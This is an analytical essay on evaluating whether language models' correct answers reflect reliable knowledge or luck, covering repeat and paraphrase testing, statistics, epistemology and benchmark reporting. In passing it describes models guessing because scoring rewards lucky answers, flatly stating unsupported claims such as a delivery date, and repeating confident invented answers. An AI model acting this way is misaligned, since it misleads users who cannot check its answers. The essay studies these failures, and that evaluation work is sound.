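Suppose two models at opposite ends of that range are tested on 1,000 right-or-wrong questions, such as whether a certain treaty is still in force. Model A is always right on 600 of them and always wrong on the other 400. Model B has an independent 60% chance of being right each time it answers a question. An evaluator asks each question five times.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Calculation for B |
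|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| Right on all five tries | 60% | 8% | 0.6⁵ |
| Right on at least one try | 60% | 99% | 1 − 0.4⁵ |
| Right by majority vote | 60% | 68% | 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ |

Running the benchmark twice is enough to tell these models apart, because B's grade will change on about 48% of the questions and A's will never change.

Milletarì and Kundu's formula for the uncertainty of an average shows the same thing. With M questions and N tries at each, the variance of the average score is

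(v + q/N) / M,

where v is the variance of the success chances across questions and q is the average of p(1 − p), the variance of a single try. For A, v is 0.24 and q is 0. For B, v is 0 and q is 0.24. With one try per question, both have a standard error of 1.5 points. With five tries, B's falls to 0.7 points, but A's stays at 1.5 because asking the same questions again reveals nothing about how A would do on different ones. So averaging does remove luck from the estimate, and B's average is actually the easier one to measure.

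The difference between the models matters to anyone who can reuse what they learn about each model. If an editor checks A's answers once, the 600 correct ones will stay correct, whereas checking B's answers doesn't show which ones it will get right next time. If A's 600 questions all concern European treaties, people can consult it on those questions and never get a wrong answer, but B isn't reliable on any topic.

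The example also supports the other side. Someone who asks a single random question and can't tell which kind it is has a 40% chance of a wrong answer from either model. If they can ask repeatedly, B is the better choice. A majority vote over 25 independent tries would raise its accuracy to about 85%, and disagreement among its answers would be a sign to check. A's wrong answers come with no such sign. Although each of B's correct answers is lucky, B has some information about every question, since voting would not help a model that guessed at random.

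But average accuracy doesn't show whether voting will help. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 30% chance on the other half. It also averages 60%, but taking the majority of five answers lowers its accuracy to about 58%, because voting makes it wrong more often on the harder half. An operator deciding whether to pay for repeated answers needs to know how the model's chances vary between questions.

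Real models fall between these extremes. Milletarì and Kundu tested Qwen-3.8-27b on simulated business tasks before and after reinforcement learning. Its average success rate rose in all five areas, including from 47.9% to 62.4% in banking support. But the share of tasks it solved at least once in 20 tries was almost the same before and after. The training seems mainly to have made the model more reliable at tasks it could already do sometimes. The average success rate doesn't show how the model improved, or that it did worse on 28 of the 104 banking tasks, although some of these declines were probably due to chance.

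Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task in two agent benchmarks. They found that over 24 months of releases, reliability improved much less than accuracy. Their consistency score for a task with success rate p is (2p − 1)², which gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0.04. But a model that always fails also scores 1, and its score falls to 0 if it improves until it succeeds half the time. Some of the gap between accuracy and consistency could therefore come from models that have started to succeed at tasks they used to fail. This may also help explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Reporting strict accuracy as well would distinguish consistent success from consistent failure.

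### New questions, single answers and training

The averaging objection depends on future questions resembling the test. Milletarì and Kundu note that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. The model that infers birthplaces from surnames and the one that has learned 70% of birthplaces, regardless of surname, both score 70% on a test where 30% of the names are misleading. If a charity that works with immigrants asks about a group in which 60% of the names are misleading, the first model's accuracy falls to 40% and the second's stays at 70%.

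A defender of averages can reply that the charity should test the models on its own kind of question. It should if it can, but the makers of a general chatbot don't know what mix of questions each user will ask. If they report accuracy separately for helpful and misleading names, users can estimate the accuracy to expect on their own mix. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* goes further, concluding that nobody should rely on systems whose successes are systematically lucky. That is too strong for shortcuts, which are dependable wherever the cue is, but it is good advice for anyone who can't tell whether the cue is dependable for their questions.

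Another reply is that people rely on single answers, not averages. Someone who asks about the dose of one medicine gains nothing from the model's being right about others. That's true, but as A and B show, it doesn't by itself favour the dependable model. The distinction helps a person with one question only if something, such as the topic or the model's stated confidence, indicates which questions the model can answer. Stated confidence can be a poor guide. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, runs succeeded 93% of the time, but the average reported confidence was 32.1%. Confidence tracked the number of errors the agent's tools had returned, which had no correlation with success.

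Luck also matters in training. Chance errors cancel out when an evaluator measures a model, but not when a developer repeatedly selects for a higher score, because guessing raises the score. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) argues that optimising for current leaderboards works against restraint. Reinforcement learning can also encourage guessing if a lucky answer earns the full reward. The reward may help the model learn that one fact, but the model can apply the habit of guessing to other questions.

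A penalty for wrong answers would remove much of this incentive to guess, without identifying which correct answers were lucky. The training argument is therefore a good reason to stop using scores that only reward correct answers, but a weaker reason to test individual answers for luck.

### Why is knowledge worth more than true belief?

Philosophers have long had a similar dispute about people. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates observes that someone with a true opinion about the road to Larissa will get there just as well as someone who knows the way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge*, Plato's own answer is that knowledge is harder to lose than true opinion. A traveller who merely has a true opinion may lose confidence and turn back if the road seems at first to go the wrong way.

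On this answer, knowledge is more useful because it lasts, but that doesn't explain why knowledge would be better if both travellers arrived. Linda Zagzebski compares true belief to a good cup of espresso, which tastes no better for having come from a reliable machine. Reliability seems to matter only because it tends to produce truth, so once a belief is true, the reliability of the process behind it adds no further value. Philosophers call this the swamping problem, because the value of truth swamps the value of reliability. It is a particular problem for process reliabilism, which seems to imply that knowledge is worth no more than a lucky true belief.

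Goldman and Olsson (2009), in *Reliabilism and the Value of Knowledge*, reply that a reliable process also makes future true beliefs more likely. Two drivers on the way to Larissa might both get the right direction from their navigation systems at the first fork, one because the system is reliable and the other by chance. They have the same true belief, but the driver with the reliable system is in a better position because that system will probably be right at the second fork too, while the other driver has no such assurance.

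Goldman and Olsson say that this extra value depends on four conditions, which normally hold but can fail. All four apply to language models:

- **The problem recurs.** A user who asks about one treaty will often ask about others.
- **The method remains available.** It does not if the developer replaces the model.
- **The person uses it again.** People tend to return to a chatbot that has given them good answers.
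- **The method works in similar cases.** A surname shortcut fails here when the next person's name is misleading.

One objection is that this makes knowledge a sign of further true beliefs and not something more valuable in itself than true belief. That may be a problem for a theory of knowledge, but an evaluator wants a sign of how the model will answer other questions. Someone who only wants one good cup of coffee doesn't need a reliable machine, but an evaluator is more like someone choosing which machine to buy. An evaluator running SimpleQA already has the answer key, so the model's answer about who won an award in 2010 is useful only as evidence about its other answers.

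Dutant (2012), in *The Value and Expected Value of Knowledge*, rejects the idea that knowledge is worth more than true belief, and attributes it to confusing value with expected value. On this view, a lucky true belief is as good as a known one, which agrees with the averaging objection that a lucky correct answer helps its user as much as any other correct answer. But users have to decide whether to trust an answer before they find out whether it is true, so they can only judge it by its expected value.

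Goldman and Olsson also offer a psychological explanation. People start by valuing reliable processes for their results and come to value them for their own sake, much as they value a good motive even when the action fails. Evaluators should be wary of valuing consistency for its own sake, because model A is just as consistent on the 400 questions it always gets wrong.

### Good informants

Edward Craig argued in 1990 that people have a concept of knowledge because they need to identify reliable informants. If I want to know when the last train leaves, it helps to have a word for the people worth asking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rival account, on which the concept's function is to mark when an inquiry can stop.

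Craig's account fits evaluations closely, because people often consult a benchmark to find out whether a model is worth asking. Average accuracy may still be enough to tell them, since an informant who is right about trains 99% of the time may be good enough. But a good informant also has to be recognisable. Someone who is right about only half the trains becomes much more useful once we know which half. The rival account suggests that tests of luck could also show when a user can stop checking a model's answers.

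### Is true belief enough?

Crispin Sartwell argued in 1991 and 1992 that knowledge is simply true belief. Aikin (2010), in *'Knowledge is True Belief' Rebutted*, presents Sartwell's main argument as a dilemma. If justification is valuable only as a means to truth, it is a way of reaching knowledge and checking for it, but not part of knowledge itself. If justification is valuable for its own sake, inquiry has two goals that can conflict, and Sartwell thinks this would make knowledge an incoherent notion.

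Aikin answers that two goals can conflict and still be combined coherently. Being a good sport means playing well and playing by the rules, though a player could sometimes do better by bending them. Aikin also describes a man who bets his house on the number three in a game of keno because he loves that number. When three comes up, the dealer may let him say that he knew it would, since only the result matters for the payout, but his wife would want more than a win before she agreed that he knew.

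Goldman and Olsson accept that "know" has a weak sense in which it means only "believe truly". If someone asks how many people in a room know that Vienna is the capital of Austria, it doesn't matter where they learned it. Correct-only scoring comes close to counting knowledge in this sense. But even Sartwell wouldn't credit every correct answer, because, as Aikin notes, he doesn't count guesses as beliefs. If a model names the right city for one wording of a question and other cities for the rest, it arguably has no belief about the answer. Sartwell would credit a correct answer that came from a stable shortcut, but not that guess.

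Aikin's own argument against Sartwell, which develops one by William Lycan, is about modesty. Anyone who accepts that knowledge is just true belief must think they know everything they believe, because they take all their beliefs to be true. They could never sincerely say "I believe this, but I don't know it." A model that followed the same principle would have no reason to distinguish an answer it could support from one it merely favoured.

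Tests of luck would have a point even under Sartwell's definition. If justification is a way of checking whether a belief is true, it is most useful to people without an answer key, which includes most users of a model.

### May a speaker state a lucky guess?

Under Timothy Williamson's proposed rule for assertion, "One must: assert p only if one knows p," flatly stating a lucky guess is improper even if the guess is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on assertion gives three arguments for the rule. First, "It is raining, but I don't know that it is raining" sounds absurd, although it could be true. Second, it seems wrong to tell someone that their lottery ticket lost when the only evidence is the long odds. Third, people often challenge a statement by asking "How do you know?", as if the speaker had claimed to know.

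Critics reply that weaker rules can explain these facts. "Are you sure?" is also a natural challenge, but few people conclude that speakers must be certain. Williamson's rule also prohibits some statements that seem proper. Someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock seems entitled to tell a friend the time, and someone who doesn't know their cat has just been stolen seems entitled to say they have a cat at home. The main rival rules treat these cases differently.

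| One should assert only what | Lucky guess, true | Stopped clock, true | Stolen cat, false |
|---|---|---|---|
| one knows | improper | improper | improper |
| is true | proper | proper | improper |
| one has good grounds for | improper | proper | proper |
| one believes | proper only if the speaker believes it | proper | proper |

Correct-only scoring matches the truth rule, the only rule in the table that always permits a true guess. Even defenders of the truth rule tend to accept that asserting such a guess seems wrong. Some say that the speaker followed the rule but deserves no praise, having had no reason to expect the statement to be true. An evaluator can object to flat guesses without accepting Williamson's rule, because the good-grounds rule also excludes them.

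Experiments on ordinary judgements first seemed to favour Williamson. John Turri found that most people thought a speaker should not make a false statement, even with good evidence for it. Later studies by Markus Kneer and by Kevin Reuter and Peter Brössel found that good grounds predicted people's judgements better. Alex Wiegmann and Neri Marsili traced the difference to the word "should", which Turri's participants apparently took to mean what would serve the speaker's aims. The evidence now favours the good-grounds rule, but the dispute continues.

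Higher stakes may require better grounds for an answer. A cook who half remembers that a frozen curry contains no cheese may reasonably say so to a guest who mildly dislikes cheese, but not to one with a deadly allergy. Mandelkern and Dorst (2022), in *Assertion is Weak*, argue that assertion requires only belief, and that belief requires fairly little confidence. If they are right, a speaker could properly state many answers that are far from certain.

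It is also unclear whether these rules apply to language models. On an account that goes back to Charles Sanders Peirce, anyone who asserts something accepts liability for penalties if it is false, and it is hard to see how a user could hold a model liable. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) finds strong reasons both for and against the view that chatbots assert things. It rejects two popular compromises, that a chatbot makes assertions on someone else's behalf and that its assertions are a kind of fiction.

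In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) described speakers with different evidence and beliefs to 12 models, to test which rule the models follow when choosing what a speaker could say. When a speaker had evidence for a claim but believed the opposite, the models had the speaker state the belief. This fits the belief rule, not the good-grounds rule. But the speakers were imaginary, so the test doesn't show how the models decide what to state when they answer factual questions themselves.

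An evaluator can apply a standard to a model's output without deciding whether the model asserts anything. *The Polite Liar* describes a model that states "Your package arrives Tuesday" without access to tracking data. The customer will take this as information and may stay home to wait. If the package does arrive on Tuesday, the statement was true but unsupported. The model could have answered properly by saying that it was guessing.

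## What it costs to measure luck, and how a benchmark could report it

Most tests for luck need more answers than an ordinary benchmark does. If an evaluator writes five paraphrases for each of 1,000 questions, the model has to give 6,000 answers instead of 1,000. The evaluator can reduce this number by retesting only the questions that the model answered correctly at first. For the model that knows 400 answers and guesses another 60 correctly, this takes 1,000 + 5 × 460 = 3,300 answers, which is 45% fewer.

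### What the cheaper design misses

The saving comes from ignoring the 540 questions that the model first got wrong. The model may get some of them right in most other wordings. On others, it may give a different wrong answer each time or repeat the same one. The design that skips these questions can't distinguish these cases.

Retesting only the originally correct answers also makes rewording look more harmful than it is. GPT-4.1's gains and losses on SimpleQA almost cancelled out under majority grading, but an evaluator who retested only those answers would have found an 11% loss and none of the gains.

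When an evaluator picks questions because the model got them right, some drop in score on a second attempt is inevitable. The model with 460 correct answers will get its 400 known answers right again, but only about six of its 60 lucky ones. Its score on these questions falls from 100% to 88% even if the second wording is no harder than the first. It will also get about 54 of the other 540 questions right, so its total stays at about 460. The fall, which statisticians call regression to the mean, is evidence of luck, but the rewording did not cause it. To separate luck from the effect of rewording, the evaluator can choose the questions by the model's answers to one paraphrase, then compare its scores on the original wording and the remaining paraphrases.

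*Hallucination-R1* tests a model only on questions it first answered correctly. In one dataset, at least one of five paraphrases led GPT-5 to a wrong answer on 26% of those questions. This figure depends on that selection and also on the paraphrases, which came from a model trained to find wordings that cause errors. During training, an AI judge checked whether each paraphrase kept the original meaning. If the judge missed a change in meaning, the paraphrase would probably have produced a "wrong" answer and earned a reward, so the training may have favoured some faulty paraphrases.

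Question selection can also distort comparisons between models. *RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) is a benchmark of multiple-choice questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered reliably in only one or two of three wordings. Llama 3.1 8B came last of ten models for consistency, behind the less accurate Mistral 7B. This is weak evidence of which model is steadier in general, because Choi chose questions on which Llama was inconsistent.

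A random subset avoids these problems and requires fewer answers. The evaluator asks all 1,000 questions once, then asks five paraphrases of each of 200 randomly chosen questions, for a total of 2,000 answers. If strict accuracy is about 40%, its standard error is 3.5 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for the full design. That is precise enough to show a large gap between accuracy and strict accuracy, but not to rank models with similar scores.

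### Agents and long answers

Repeating a test costs much more when the model is an agent that searches the web or uses other tools, because each run may involve dozens of steps. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, tried five paraphrases of it, and added tests with failing tools and altered data formats. One of their benchmarks, GAIA, has 165 tasks, so the repeats and paraphrases alone take at least 1,650 runs per model. The cost is also hard to predict, since agents used very different amounts of computation on different runs of the same task. If an agent searches the live web, its answer may change only because the search results changed. The evaluator can rule this out by saving the pages and replaying them.

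Testers do fewer runs when each run is expensive. Artificial Analysis runs its long office-work tasks and a set of 657 business-software tasks only once, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. It runs a coding test three times and a test on long PDF documents five times.

Comparing the answers takes additional computation. Wu and colleagues collected 60 answers to each question, which required tens of millions of judgements about whether answers matched, and they used a small open model to make them. They tested ten additional models on only one of their six benchmarks because many of those models were slow or expensive to run.

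### Grading errors that look like luck

A single wrong grade is enough to fail a question under strict accuracy. Suppose a model is always right, but the grader rejects 2% of correct answers, independently of one another. Average accuracy is 98%, close to the truth, but strict accuracy over ten wordings is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%. On the other 18% of questions, the grader's errors are indistinguishable from unstable knowledge. Accepting wrong answers inflates any-wording accuracy. If the grader accepts 2% of wrong answers, a model that is always wrong will get credit for at least one of ten wordings on 18% of questions.

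Paraphrases that change a question's meaning lower the score further. If the evaluator uses the original wording and five paraphrases, and each paraphrase has a 3% chance of changing the meaning, the perfect model's strict accuracy with the same grader would be 0.98⁶ × 0.97⁵, or 76%.

Mistakes in the answer key are different because they affect every wording of a question. If 2% of the reference answers are wrong, a perfect model loses only two points of strict accuracy, but its failures on those questions look like consistent errors. In τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, earlier researchers had found faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. On these, the agents were more accurate and their confidence matched their results better. They were not reliably more consistent, which makes sense because a good agent fails every run of a task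 when the key is wrong.

Poor grading has made models look less stable than they are. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same questions with 12 versions of the instructions. On a multiple-choice science test, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points, when they scored it by the probabilities it gave to the options. When another language model graded Gemma's written answers, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

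Hua and colleagues varied the instructions and answer format but not the questions, so this result doesn't show that paraphrase tests are unnecessary. They also had people grade GPT-4.1-mini's answers to 50 SimpleQA questions, and 88% of the questions got the same grade under all 12 versions of the prompt. But questions the model always gets wrong also count as agreement. In Faghih and colleagues' study, GPT-4.1-mini answered only about 16% of SimpleQA questions correctly, so the 12% with mixed grades could include many of the questions it can answer at all.

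Evaluators can reduce grading errors by using several judges. Faghih and colleagues used four AI judges and accepted a grade only if at least three agreed, including the two they considered strongest. This helps less if the judges tend to make the same mistakes. Evaluators can also check the rejected answers by hand. For the perfect model, asked 1,000 questions in ten wordings each, that means reading about 200 of the 10,000 answers.

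As another safeguard, the evaluator can add control questions whose answers the model almost certainly knows, such as the capital of France, and reword and grade them in the same way as the real questions. If strict accuracy on the controls is only 90%, the test itself probably causes much of the shortfall. The controls should have the same kind of answers as the real questions, because a grader may recognise "Paris" more easily than a long chemical name.

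Graders need maintenance after a benchmark is in regular use. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in August that better grading had slightly raised scores on several of its tests. One fix was to a banking test whose grader had incorrectly scored some runs in which the agent recovered from a setback.

### Six answers to one question

Six answers about the same treaty mostly measure the same piece of knowledge, so they don't count as six independent observations. Milletarì and Kundu's formula for repeated tries also covers repeated wordings. For n questions in m wordings each, with average accuracy p, the squared standard error can be written as

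p(1 − p)/(nm) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the grades for two wordings of the same question. It is 0 if the grades for different wordings are unrelated, and 1 if the model gets each question either always right or always wrong.

With 1,000 questions, six wordings of each and 60% accuracy, treating all 6,000 answers as independent gives a standard error of 0.6 points. If ρ is 0.8, the correct standard error is 1.4 points, and the 6,000 answers provide only as much information as 1,200 independent ones. A two-point lead over another model could easily be due to chance, even though it would look convincing with the smaller standard error.

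The remedy is to average the grades for each question first, then calculate the standard error from the 1,000 averages. This matters most for small benchmarks. Five runs of 26 τ-bench tasks give 130 results. At 60% accuracy, treating those results as independent gives a standard error of 4.3 points, but if an agent passes either all five runs of a task or none, the correct figure is 9.6 points.

An evaluator who only wants a more precise accuracy score should therefore write new questions instead of paraphrases. Jackson and colleagues' 6,000 separate questions give a standard error of about 0.6 points at the same accuracy. Paraphrases are worth using only if the evaluator wants to know how stable the answers are.

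### Training for consistency

Once benchmarks report consistency, developers will have a reason to train for it. This could make correct answers more dependable, but it could also make errors more stable. The danger is clearest when training rewards consistency alone. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes training models to give the same answer when a question about a medical image is paraphrased. The models learned to give one answer, such as "Yes", to every question, which made them perfectly consistent but useless. The researchers had to add a second term to the training objective to reward correct answers.

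Choi's consistency score has the same weakness. It measures how much a model's accuracy on a question varies across three wordings, averages this spread over all questions and takes the negative logarithm, so higher is better. A model that gets every wording wrong has no spread, so it receives the best possible score.

Choi trained three small models to restate each question, paraphrase it and check that they would still choose the same option. The table shows their accuracy in per cent and their consistency scores before and after training.

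| Model | General knowledge: accuracy | Consistency | Mathematics: accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.1 → 79.8 | 2.19 → 2.63 | 73.8 → 68.5 | 1.92 → 2.32 |
| Mistral 7B | 69.7 → 73.5 | 2.66 → 2.85 | 34.4 → 40.5 | 2.73 → 2.62 |
| Qwen3 4B | 80.2 → 82.1 | 2.85 → 2.92 | 94.2 → 95.1 | 4.49 → 4.86 |

On general knowledge, both measures improved for all three models. In mathematics, Llama became more consistent and less accurate, while Mistral did the reverse. We would expect Llama's result if some of its unstable answers had become consistently wrong, but Choi didn't report how often the models were consistently wrong.

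*Hallucination-R1* gives a little more information. The researchers trained Qwen3 8B on difficult paraphrases and tested it on eight paraphrases of each question, minus any that changed the meaning. Their results for one dataset imply the following shares of questions:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right in every wording | 6.1% | 16.9% |
| Right in some wordings | 32.3% | 18.5% |
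| Right in no wording | 61.7% | 64.6% |

Most of the reduction in mixed results came from questions that the model now got right every time. But the share it never got right also rose by about three points, and by six when DeepSeek-V3 wrote the test paraphrases. The model may have occasionally guessed some of these correctly before the training. The figures don't show whether it now repeats one wrong answer, gives several or abstains, so we can't tell whether the training made its errors more consistent.

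*Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) reports that rewarding only agreement between answers raised the accuracy of a system that looks up documents from 51.5% to 61.0% on a trivia test. The proposed explanation is that correct answers recur across different wordings of a question more often than invented ones, so rewarding agreement tends to favour them. A further term in the training objective kept the model close to its original behaviour, which prevented it from giving the same answer to every question.

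The same paper acknowledges that the method can produce consistent errors, but argues that these are better than inconsistent ones because they are more predictable. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2024), in *How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?*, instead prefer wrong answers to be inconsistent. Which is better depends on who has to find the error. A developer with an answer key can find a consistent error once and correct it, but a user without a key can only ask again, and a different answer would warn them that the first may be wrong.

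Users may already be losing this warning. *Too Consistent to Detect* defined errors that persist across repeated samples, and *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) measured how common they are among confident errors. In models that had been trained from text predictors into assistants, 68.4% of confident errors came back as the same invented answer in ten samples. Some repetition is expected because the researchers selected errors made with high confidence. More worryingly, a measure of how much repeated answers differ in meaning distinguished right from wrong answers fairly well before this training (AUROC 0.78), but barely better than chance afterwards (0.51).

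### Scores that combine accuracy and consistency

Zheng, Lapata and Pan propose a score that rewards consistent correct answers and penalises consistent errors. They call it the net consistently correct rate:

(share correct × consistency when correct) − (share wrong × consistency when wrong).

The consistency test turns each question into 20 multiple-choice versions. The options are the model's original answer, three similar alternatives, and "unsure". An answer's consistency is the share of versions in which the model picks it again. The score adds the consistency of correct answers and subtracts that of wrong ones, each weighted by how often they occur. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly with a consistency of 0.9, and 30% wrongly with a consistency of 0.5. Its score is 0.54 − 0.15 = 0.39. If training raises the consistency of its errors to 0.8, the score falls to 0.30,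 whereas a score based on consistency alone would rise.

This is a better target for training than consistency alone, but it can still hide large differences. Take the two models that both average 60% on right-or-wrong questions. Model A always gets the same 600 right, and model B has a 60% chance on every question. If we measure consistency by repeating the questions, their scores are:

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
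|---|---|---|
| Correct minus wrong | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Net consistently correct rate | 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.20 | 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.20 |
| Right on all five tries | 0.60 | 0.08 |

Model A gains exactly as much from its consistent correct answers as it loses from its consistent errors, so the score can't show that one model is entirely predictable and the other isn't.

In tests of 26 models from 2024 or earlier, Zheng, Lapata and Pan found that models more consistent when right were usually also more consistent when wrong. The correlation was about 0.8 in two of their three prompt settings. Larger models also tended to repeat their errors more. Consistency therefore seems to be partly a general trait of a model, and high consistency is weak evidence that a model's answers are right.

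For agents, researchers often use pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task. It applies the idea of strict accuracy to repeated runs instead of different wordings. If an agent succeeds on four of five runs, both runs succeeded in six of the ten possible pairs, so the estimate of pass^2 for that task is 0.6. The evaluator then averages the estimates over tasks. This measure separates models A and B, but it treats all failures alike, whether the agent asked for help or refunded the wrong customer.

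Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness to paraphrases by dividing average accuracy on paraphrases by accuracy on the original wording. In this ratio, answers that become correct when a question is reworded offset answers that become wrong. GPT-4.1 would score about 0.98 on SimpleQA, although only about 65% of its originally correct answers stayed correct in every wording.

### What developers and testers report

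Factuality reports now normally include error rates and abstention. For AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis publishes accuracy, hallucination rate and cost per task alongside the net score. It also compares scores on public questions with scores on private ones. The two were almost identical across 86 models, so leaked questions don't seem to have inflated the public scores. It lists no measure of whether a model answers consistently when a question is reworded.

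The company's overall Intelligence Index also takes errors into account. According to the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, AA-Omniscience accuracy makes up 10% of the index, and the non-hallucination rate (100% minus the hallucination rate) makes up 5%. If the index simply adds these percentages, the model that can answer 400 of 1,000 questions without guessing scores 4 + 5 = 9 points by abstaining on the rest. If it guesses on the rest and gets 60 right, it scores 4.6 points, all from accuracy. The index therefore discourages this kind of guessing, but it doesn't distinguish lucky correct answers from reliable ones.

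Developers report similar figures. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes the main measure as correct minus incorrect answers. On a set of hard questions, the model answered 60.1% correctly and was unsure on 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong and a net score of about 33. Anthropic reported that the later Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was slightly lower, so a reader who saw only that score would have missed that the model had become noticeably more willing to answer.

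Long answers need different measures because one response can contain several claims. For GPT-5, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports the share of claims that were wrong, the share of responses with a major error and the number of correct claims per response. The last figure shows whether a model makes fewer errors by saying less. The standard GPT-5 model got 9.6% of its claims wrong, compared with 12.9% for GPT-4o, but it also made fewer correct claims per response (5.9, compared with 6.8).

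Some strict scores would take almost no extra work to add. Artificial Analysis already runs several tests three or five times, so it could calculate pass^3 or pass^5 from the existing answers. Paraphrases and contrast pairs would need new questions, new runs and more checking.

### A report card for one model

Suppose an evaluator tests a model on 1,000 factual questions, each in six wordings, and on 100 contrast pairs. On 80 of the questions, the model gives the same wrong answer to all six wordings. When the evaluator runs those wordings again, the model repeats that answer every time on 70 of the 80.

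| Measure | Result | Standard error (points) | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62% | 1.5 | 1,000 |
| Error rate | 18% | 1.2 | no more |
| Abstention | 20% | 1.3 | no more |
| Strict accuracy, six wordings | 47% | 1.6 | 5,000 more |
| Consistent errors | 7% | 0.8 | 480 more |
| Contrast pairs passed | 44% | 5.0 | 200 more |

The first three results come from the original wordings. Of the 620 questions that the model first answered correctly, it failed 150 in at least one other wording. The evaluator should report whether the model abstained or gave a wrong answer on these. If it abstained without ever answering wrongly on 90 of them and gave a wrong answer on the other 60, about 10% of its original correct answers were unsafe.

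The contrast pairs reveal a separate problem. If the model gets 88 of the 100 questions right where a familiar cue points to the correct answer, but only 46 where the cue misleads, it probably relies heavily on shortcuts.

Accuracy, error rate and abstention rate are worth reporting for any model, since a single run provides all three. They may be enough for a trivia game, where a wrong answer only loses a player some points. Strict accuracy adds little if the game always uses the same wording, but the developer might test a few paraphrases if players type their own questions.

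The whole card is worth reporting for medical advice. Patients describe the same problem in many ways, so the evaluator needs to know whether rewording a question can produce a wrong answer. Consistent errors are especially dangerous because a patient who asks again will get the same bad advice. This example has only 70 consistent errors, so a doctor could read them all. Contrast pairs can test details that change the right answer, such as whether a patient asking about a medicine is an adult or a child.

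Collecting the model's answers may be the cheapest part of measuring luck. If a doctor needs 15 minutes to write and check each contrast pair, 100 pairs take 25 hours. Halving the standard error would take 400 pairs, or 100 hours. For a trivia game, that money would be better spent on more questions.

A single combined score would hide the choices these users have to make. The invented model's net score is 62 − 18 = 44. A more cautious model that answers 48% correctly and 4% wrongly, and abstains on the other 48%, also scores 44. The first is better for the trivia game, and the second is probably better for medical advice. A different formula could separate them, but it would have to fix how bad an error is compared with an abstention, which depends on the use.

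Rabanser and colleagues exclude the harm caused by failures from their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare disasters. They suggest that organisations set minimum levels for individual measures before moving an agent from a trial to real work. A hospital that tolerated wrong answers on at most 1% of questions would reject both of these models, even if they tied for first place by net score.
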